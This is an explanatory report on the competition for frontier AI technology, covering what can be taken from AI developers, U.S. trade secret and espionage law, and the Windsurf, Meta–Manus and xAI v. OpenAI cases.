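# Competition for advanced AI technology and the risk that others take it

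## What can be taken from an AI developer, who wants it and how they get it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies increasingly sell AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error messages and correct the faults before anyone looks at the result.

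A rival company or a government that wants advanced AI can build it, which is slow and expensive, or gain control of what a developer already has through theft, purchase or state power. Capture here means gaining control in any of these ways, unlike "regulatory capture", which is an industry's hold over the agency that oversees it. Some captures are ordinary business deals, some are crimes, and others are acts of government whose legality the developer disputes. How much the taker gains depends on what it acquires.

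### What a frontier developer owns

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines them similarly and covers the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the National Law Review. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of everything the developer spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use such a model, a thief would also need only its architecture and enough chips to run it. The architecture is the structure of the model before training begins, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The estimated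 cost of running the model was then less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The file is useless without chips to run it. It is also large, several terabytes for a leading model of 2024, which makes copying easier to notice. Models have still leaked, and RAND pointed to examples from Meta and the French company Mistral. At least one of these was among the best models at the time, and the leak could not be reversed.

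A model on its own only returns text. The scaffold is the software around it that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Many engineers call this software a harness, as in the title of the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). Although "scaffold" can cover all of this software, some people separate the terms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop.

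In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the full source code of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in a file published with an update. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file on 31 March, and within hours people had copied the code to multiple public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code but not the weights of the Claude model. Anthropic blamed human error and denied that there had been a security breach. Since some of Claude Code's abilities come from the leaked scaffold, Nolan wrote, a competitor could study the code to improve its own products. It would still need a model to use with the scaffold, either its own or one that it pays to use.

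The source code that developers use for training has a similar limit. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a copy would save a rival a lot of engineering work. But to produce a model, the rival would still need data and chips, and would have to pay for the training run.

Training methods are harder to keep secret than code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined how developers might protect the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models. Yet some of the most important techniques can be described in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design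 behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

As an example of a method that could be taken, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards the answers that people prefer. A rival that learned of it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. In that respect, a method can be worth more than any single set of weights. The rival would have needed chips, data and able engineers to use the method, and someone who takes a method but lacks these may do better to sell it.

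Much of a developer's training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so others can get it too. Its value comes from the developer's work in choosing and cleaning it, and from any data the developer produced itself. Someone who takes the data avoids that work but still has to train a model.

Unreleased results include test scores, records of experiments and plans for future products. Nolan reports that Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public days before the Claude Code leak, including a draft announcement of a powerful model known internally as Mythos. A rival who reads such a document learns what is possible and roughly when to expect it, but probably not how to do it. The advantage may be short-lived, since competitors often reach the same result independently.

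The last asset is what the staff know. Experienced researchers know which approaches worked and which wasted months, and often nobody has written this down. A company that hires them also gets their judgement on future problems. It does not get the exact settings, code or data, which few people could reproduce from memory. A dispute between two makers of components for chip manufacturing suggests how much documents can add to what people know. In 2018 three senior engineers left Comet for its competitor XP Power and took thousands of confidential files with them. They delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines in nine days, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026).

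### Who wants it

Rival firms are the most obvious takers, and they have more legal options than anyone else. They can offer to buy the company, try to hire its staff, or buy its products and study them.

Foreign states have intelligence services, and some also direct or sponsor companies that can use the technology. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call model weights priority targets for these services, and the experts they consulted consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services. The experts' testimony is good reason to expect attempts, but weak evidence of how many succeed.

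Criminals may want to sell what they take, demand money for its return or run a model without the developer's restrictions. RAND classifies attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000. A crime syndicate or an industrial-espionage outfit has the equivalent of ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in the same class because guarding against them costs a developer about as much. The top class is the most capable states, which can devote the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion to one target over several years. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match a developer's defences to these classes.

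The developer's own government does not fit well on that scale. It is often a customer, and it can make rules about who else may be one. It may want to use a system on its own terms or keep it from others, neither of which requires stealing a copy.

### How they get it

Buying the whole company is the most complete way to get what an AI developer has. The buyer gets its code, its data, any weights it owns and the right to use them, along with the staff for as long as they choose to stay. A licence gives less, and both require a willing seller. Governments can also block some deals.

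Hiring a developer's employees is lawful in itself and gives the new employer their skills. Legal problems arise when a recruit brings files or discloses secrets, and the new employer's liability may then depend on what it knew and encouraged.

Someone with only a customer's access to a model can copy its behaviour while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The technique, called distillation, involves asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. It is unauthorised if the original model's owner forbids it.

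An insider is an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access to take or expose technology. Some act for their own gain, but an outsider can also recruit an insider through bribery, extortion or seduction, or place a candidate in a job. The specialists at RAND's workshop ranked leaks through people as the greatest concern for training methods, including leaks by employees who mean no harm but talk too freely at conferences or among friends.

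Intrusion covers digital and physical break-ins from outside, through means such as stolen passwords, software flaws, a compromised supplier or a hidden microphone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques for acquiring AI know-how, in nine categories that also include recruiting insiders, and note that a real operation usually combines several techniques in sequence. The workshop's participants, about 20 experts, judged some techniques feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems. Because these ratings are expert judgments, they indicate where a developer is weak but don't measure how often attackers have exploited those weaknesses.

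Only states can use legal compulsion. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. Export controls let a government forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreign countries or persons. A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of that supplier in government work. Export controls and designations give the state control over whom the developer may serve, but do not give it the technology.

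### What counts as a trade secret

AI companies rely heavily on secrecy because other legal protections suit them poorly. Gatto and Walter explain in *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* that a patent requires the owner to publish the invention, and that copyright does not cover functional matters such as a model's architecture or training methods. Trade secret protection requires no registration and can last indefinitely, as long as the information stays secret.

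The federal test for a trade secret has three parts, which judges in the western states explain to juries using the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. First, the information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Second, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Third, it must have economic value because it is secret. Gatto and Walter think weights, training methods, hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) and curated data can all qualify. Even a compilation of public information can qualify if the combination is new and secret.

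When a company hires a competitor's employee, facts the employee learned at the old job may be trade secrets even if the employee has only memorised them, but personal skills, talents and abilities are not. The two are hard to separate in AI because much of the know-how is judgement about what to try next.

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), forbids some uses of a secret by people who know that it reached them by accident or mistake. But after a leak such as that of Claude Code, the owner will struggle to argue that the contents are still secret once thousands of strangers have copied the file.

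### Civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The owner must prove misappropriation. A defendant misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Disclosing or using the secret without consent also counts in certain circumstances, such as when the defendant got it through a person who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. Older cases about physical goods do not settle whether distillation is closer to espionage or to the lawful study of a product on sale.

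The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* allows a court to order the defendant to stop and to award damages for the owner's loss and the defendant's gain. If the taking was wilful and malicious, the court can award a further sum of up to twice those damages. In extraordinary circumstances it can have the material seized before the defendant hears of the case. It cannot bar a person from taking a job, and any conditions it sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the taking or should have discovered it.

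A trade secret case can be hard to win even when the evidence looks strong. A jury awarded Comet $40 million against XP Power, but the appeals court threw out the judgment in July 2026. The trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable, but the federal act requires the owner to prove that it was not. One of the three appeals judges dissented because he thought Comet's evidence was so strong that the error made no difference. The parties now face a new trial, eight years after the engineers left.

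### Two crimes under the Economic Espionage Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 uses the same definition of a trade secret but creates two crimes, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Both cover anyone who knowingly steals, copies, transmits or receives a trade secret without authorisation, but they differ in whom the taking is meant to help.

To convict someone of theft of trade secrets, the government must show that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to ten years in prison.

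Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. Benefiting a foreign company without such ties is not enough. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), prosecutors need not show an intent to injure the owner or any link to commerce, and the benefit may be strategic or reputational as well as economic. The maximum sentence rises to 15 years, with a fine of up to $5 million for an individual.

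A defendant can be guilty of either crime even if the intended benefit never arrives. Someone who attempts or conspires to take a trade secret can also be guilty even if the material turns out not to be one. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, it is enough that the defendant reasonably believed it was. A conviction therefore establishes what the defendant did and intended, but may not show whether any rival or foreign state gained from it.

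The table sets each asset against the routes by which a taker might reach it.

| Asset | Purchase | Hiring | Copying through outputs | Insider | Intrusion | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Imitation only | Yes | Yes | Access, or limits on use |
| Scaffold and other source code | Yes | Know-how only | In part | Yes | Yes | Access, or limits on use |
| Training methods | Yes | What staff may lawfully use | Hints | Yes | Yes | Written records |
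| Training data | Yes | No | Answers serve as new data | Yes | Yes | Access, or limits on use |
| Unreleased results | Yes | No, if staff keep their duty of secrecy | No | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| Staff knowledge | While staff stay | Yes | No | Through talk | Recordings and messages | Little, if staff resign |

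## Windsurf and Manus: buying a company for its AI agents

Windsurf and Manus were start-ups that made AI agents, and both attracted offers of billions of dollars from much larger companies. Windsurf, an American company formerly named Codeium, sold an editor in which programmers write code with an agent's help. Manus, which began in China and later moved to Singapore, sold a general-purpose agent for tasks such as research, travel booking and financial analysis. Neither was a frontier developer, and they mostly offered buyers their scaffold, their customers and people who knew how to make agents useful.

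### OpenAI's bid for Windsurf

By February 2025 Windsurf had annual recurring revenue (what its current subscriptions would bring in over a year) of about $40 million. Only Cursor had more among AI code editors, according to *Failed OpenAI Windsurf Acquisition* by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Sacra says the deal appealed to OpenAI because it could have put its models into an editor that developers already used, sold the editor together with ChatGPT, and used a stream of real coding sessions to improve the models.

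Bloomberg reported in early May that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the purchase never closed. In July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the exclusivity period had expired, which left Windsurf free to deal with others. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, part of the difficulty was that OpenAI's existing commitments to Microsoft, an investor, would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's intellectual property. Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot.

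### What Google and Cognition each took

News of Google's deal came within hours, on Friday 11 July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, roughly 40 employees by Sacra's count, to work on coding agents at Google DeepMind. Windsurf's ownership did not change, but Google took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Windsurf could still use the technology and license it to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing The Information, put the price at around $2.4 billion, including several years' pay for the new staff.

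Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed behind, and Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive. Start-up employees usually earn their shares gradually, through a process called vesting, and often receive none until they have worked for a year. According to All Global News, Windsurf employees who had joined within the past year got no payout from Google's deal. The report is second-hand, but it fits the terms the next buyer offered.

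Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, first spoke to Windsurf after five o'clock that Friday and had an agreement by Monday morning, its president said. It bought the product, the trademark and the intellectual property and took on the whole remaining team, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf. The companies did not disclose the price. Cognition promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the deal, waived the minimum vesting period, and accelerated the vesting of shares for work already done. In August, The Information reported that Cognition had laid off 30 of the Windsurf staff and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so.

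### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Zeff (2025), in *Cognition, maker of the AI coding agent Devin, acquires Windsurf*, called Google's arrangement a "reverse-acquihire". In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a small firm mainly to get its staff. In the reverse form, the larger company hires the people it wants, pays the firm for a licence and leaves the firm with its existing owners. The firm can pass the licence fee on to its investors. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* estimates that about $1.2 billion of Google's money went to investors and about the same amount to pay for the hired team. For a team of 40, that would average $30 million each, although the founders probably received much more than the others.

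The licence also protects the hiring company. An employer that recruits a rival's engineers may be sued over trade secrets, as OpenAI was by xAI. Because Google had licensed Windsurf's technology, it had much less reason to worry about what its recruits remembered or reused.

American law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before they complete large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence does not normally count as one, because the owner keeps the technology and the right to use it. The agencies may still investigate, but the staff can change jobs without waiting for them. Regulators can also treat such a deal as a merger. Britain's competition authority did so in 2024, when Microsoft hired nearly the whole team of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology, but it cleared the deal.

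The larger company gets a working team within days, and the firm's investors get much of their money without a sale. The employees left behind carry most of the risk. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, all shareholders would have had a claim on the same $3 billion, whereas about half of Google's payment went to people Google had picked. Customers also risk being left with a product whose designers have gone. In defence of these deals, founders are as free to change jobs as anyone else, and Windsurf remained valuable enough for Cognition to want it. But the remaining staff got better terms because a buyer appeared over a single weekend.

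When an agent is open source, anyone can already use its code, so there may be little to acquire except the person who made it. OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to lead its work on personal agents, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for Chambers, a legal publisher. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in about 2023 and became Manus's official developer. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and in mid-2025 it moved its headquarters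 and most of its China-based employees to Singapore.

American critics had objected to the investment. One feared that the Chinese Communist Party would use the technology to challenge the United States "economically and militarily" (Fortune, 2025). Manus therefore had reasons to appear less Chinese on both sides of the Pacific.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. It said it would keep selling subscriptions and operating from Singapore. Neither company disclosed the price, but the Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion (Fortune, 2025), and another press estimate was $2.5 billion. Manus then had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain, and it planned to offer Manus's agents throughout its consumer and business products.

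The companies did not wait for China's approval. Meta began building Manus technology into its chatbots and into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

### The Chinese review

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to Meta's purchase of Manus on 8 January 2026. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, told reporters that companies must comply with Chinese law when they invest overseas, export technology, transfer data or make cross-border acquisitions, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). The ministry said it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied, but it did not accuse either company of breaking a particular rule.

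In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Both men lived in Singapore. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reported that they could still travel within China and that Meta maintained the transaction had complied fully with the law.

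The status of this restriction is unclear. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance to stay, not a formal exit ban. On 2 April the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. All the press accounts relied on unnamed sources, but several news organisations reported the restriction. In late April Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, still described the founders as confined to China while their former staff worked at Meta's office in Singapore.

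China's authority over the sale came from its rules on foreign investment, even though the buyer was American and the company was registered in Singapore. Under *外商投资安全审查办法*, the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, the state can review investment in China that may affect national security, even if the foreign investor makes it indirectly. Anyone who would gain control of a company in certain sensitive fields must file before investing. These fields include important information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Control can mean holding more than half of the shares, having enough votes to sway the board, or otherwise having power over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

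Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a review can go through three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and that officials can extend the third. Officials can clear an investment, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. If a prohibited investment has already gone ahead, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law allows no appeal to a court or within the administration.

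On 27 April the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw. The commission's one-sentence statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) described the prohibition as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

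The order concerned the Manus "project", and lawyers noticed that this word does not refer to any particular company. The law firm O'Melveny took it as a sign that the NDRC was looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. In the similar Chambers analysis, China could treat the sale as indirect foreign investment in a Chinese project because research on Manus had begun in China, the core team came from there, and Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. This reconstruction is plausible, but the NDRC has not explained which companies, technology, data or people it counted as part of the project.

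It is also unclear whether Manus broke China's export rules. Zhou thinks the likely concerns included the transfer of restricted technology, since engineers had developed much of Manus's system in China. But Chambers points out that the relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers technologies such as speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Public evidence does not show that the entry covers Manus's technology, and the authorities have not announced any finding that it does.

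### Undoing the purchase

Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta also told its own employees to phase out Manus, and that Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

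Later that month, a larger plan emerged for early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026). Tencent would still hold only a minority stake, and Benchmark would not take part, according to *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting. These reports describe negotiations and do not establish what Meta finally received.

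TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its original founding team by early September. On 8 October its parent, identified as the Beijing company in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested. Manus had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. An unnamed source in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) said Manus will not begin the listing process before 2027.

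### Should a state be able to block such a sale?

China's supporters argue that the country helped create Manus, which Meta bought. The Chambers analysis points to China's data, cheap electricity, good infrastructure and relatively inexpensive engineers. If founders use these to build a product and then sell it to an American company, China loses the technology just as it becomes valuable. The buyer may also want to remove a competitor. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, defended the review by citing critical technology, data security and the complex restructuring before the sale. Zhou adds that the sale would have moved skilled staff abroad and strengthened China's main rival in AI.

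Much of this is an argument for industrial policy, and it would apply to almost any successful start-up. The security case is harder to judge because the NDRC gave no reasons. Zhou attributes Manus's value to its algorithms, system architecture and coordination of several models. These are useful to own, but a competitor can build its own scaffold much more easily than it can train a frontier model. Soon after its release, OpenClaw drew attention away from Manus. Losing an experienced team probably mattered more to China than losing any code, and so did the example the sale would have set for other founders.

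That example is also the main argument against the veto. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. Investors will pay less for a start-up if its most likely buyers can't acquire it, and ambitious founders may respond by leaving China before they build anything. The rules give them little guidance on how much of a Chinese connection is too much. Chambers notes that companies can consult officials, answer questions and offer changes before a ruling, and infers that such talks probably took place and failed, though the published decision doesn't confirm this. The NDRC denies that it wants to keep foreign money out. "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," its spokesman Li Chao said, according to Deng in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*.

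The United States has similar powers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A 2018 law extended its reviews to some minority investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. A separate rule, in effect since January 2025, restricts American investment in certain Chinese AI companies. The government mainly worries that a rival state could obtain data and technology through a company it can pressure, or use American money and expertise to develop its own technology.

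TikTok is the best-known test of the American argument. In 2017 its Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly, an American business that became part of TikTok. The US government ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business in 2020, and Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, citing the data of roughly 170 million American users. ByteDance now holds less than 20% of the joint venture that runs the business. TikTok's connection to the United States was clearer than Manus's connection to China in 2025, because TikTok still had users, data and operations in the United States. Unlike Manus, TikTok could also read the government's reasons and challenge the law in court.

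Publishing the reasons for a veto makes it easier to contest but does not remove its drawbacks. American founders also lose potential buyers, and a broad definition of national security can protect domestic companies from competition. As Chambers observes, each government can use the other's arguments, so a company with ties to both countries may need permission from two rival governments to sell itself. A veto does at least leave the company in private hands, unlike proposals for state ownership of AI companies.

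Licence-and-hire deals could make these powers less effective. If Meta had hired Manus's engineers and taken a non-exclusive licence instead of buying shares, a regulator would have found it harder to show that Meta controlled the company. China might still have acted, because its definition of control includes power over staff and technology, and its export rules can cover licences. The reported limits on the founders' travel also suggest that China can influence people as well as companies.

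### What each developer kept

Windsurf still had most of its business after Google's deal. When Cognition bought it, it had $82 million in annual revenue and more than 350 business customers, according to McKay, in *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. The purchase more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue. Wang told staff that "so much of what makes us great is intact", VentureBeat reported, though he acknowledged the loss of the founders and the research team. Windsurf had lost much of its ability to invent its next product, and by Monday it had also given up its independence.

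Windsurf regained full access to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had reduced that access in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A company that owns only a scaffold depends on model suppliers who may not want to serve a rival's subsidiary, so a bid can damage the company even if the sale never happens.

Manus recovered its independence, founders and product. Under Meta, its annualized revenue had grown from about $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by July 2026, according to the Financial Times' sources, although one doubted that the growth would continue without Meta. Manus's parent company had reportedly sought new funding at a valuation of $4 billion, about double what Meta had agreed to pay, but Manus now has far fewer potential buyers.

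Manus has also deleted some user data. *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that, to meet regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions, the company would delete what some users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day it announced the sale. Those users could back up their data first. Meta has given back the company, but Meta's engineers worked alongside the Manus team for about five months and still have the knowledge they gained, which no order can remove.

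## xAI against OpenAI: hiring a rival's engineers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI recruited staff from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. Google had bought a licence when it hired Windsurf's engineers, which gave it some protection against claims that they had brought secrets with them, but OpenAI had no such licence from xAI. In August xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and in September it sued OpenAI. A federal judge in San Francisco then had to decide what, beyond hiring people who know a competitor's secrets, makes a company liable for taking them.

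### The suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares that summer, in sales the company arranged partly to keep him. He received the last of the cash on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

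On his last day Li signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from its security software. Li had already left. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends, among other precautions, closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling shares or interviewing elsewhere. Li was doing both, and xAI knew at least about the shares.

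xAI says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in two meetings and in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and covered his tracks. He then agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. But xAI alleges that he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed a week earlier, and said he could not remember it. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit against him was still pending in June 2026.

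xAI's complaint against Li describes what he copied only vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. xAI claimed these could save a competitor billions of dollars in research, though it made that estimate while seeking damages. It later alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code base.

xAI did get quick help from the court. A temporary restraining order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer, according to Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*. The order rested on alleged copying, not just on what Li knew, and would end once the files were gone.

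### What xAI alleged against OpenAI, and the reply

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to gain access to its secrets, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). The secrets supposedly included source code and xAI's methods for getting data centres running quickly.

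Some of xAI's allegations about Li depended on timing. The company alleged that he revealed confidential information in a presentation to OpenAI on 13 July, while he was applying for the job. On 24 July an OpenAI recruiter told him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she had sent him a link. xAI believed the link led to cloud storage, and said that Li uploaded the source code to his own cloud account the next day.

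Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied source code from his work laptop to a personal device after accepting OpenAI's offer. xAI also complained about a finance executive who took a data-centre job at OpenAI, but did not allege that he had copied anything. xAI made many of its claims about OpenAI's own role "on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a client suspects but does not know first-hand.

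In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) published the recruiter's emails and said that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li could not upload files. It also said that Li had never worked for OpenAI or sent it any code. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) denied that the presentation of 13 July had taken place and pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI on 2 September.

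OpenAI said the finance executive had resigned over unlawful activity he saw at xAI and had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. It blamed the other departures on Musk's management and called the suit an attempt to frighten people who wanted to leave. OpenAI also said its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI what was missing, so they could check whether any of it had reached OpenAI, and that xAI sued without answering. No court has tested these statements at a trial.

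### Two dismissals

OpenAI asked the judge, Rita Lin, to dismiss the case before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make its legal claim plausible, rather than merely possible.

xAI could have met this test by alleging facts which suggested that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used its secrets, or had induced the engineers to steal them. It could also have relied on vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answerable for what employees do in the course of their work. For that, it needed signs that former xAI staff had used the secrets after they started at OpenAI.

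Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged any of these things. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). Several employees had left at about the same time, dealt with the same recruiter and downloaded files while negotiating, but xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the files or made anyone's job depend on bringing them.

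xAI's success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. As Tishler points out, the restraining order kept him from starting work there, so xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets as an OpenAI employee. xAI probably had little choice, because leaving Li free to start would have risked the very disclosure it feared.

Judge Lin gave xAI until 17 March to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

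The new version concentrated on Li's alleged presentation. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted the secrets of Grok 4, released in July 2025, because it knew that its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning. According to xAI, OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and in other late stages of training that Li understood. xAI had alleged a motive, but it still had to connect it to something OpenAI did.

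On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to refile. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that the question alone does not suggest OpenAI pressed Li for anything confidential. xAI also had not shown that the OpenAI engineers knew he might have disclosed secrets. Stempel reports that Lin thought a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that xAI had at most described the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation.

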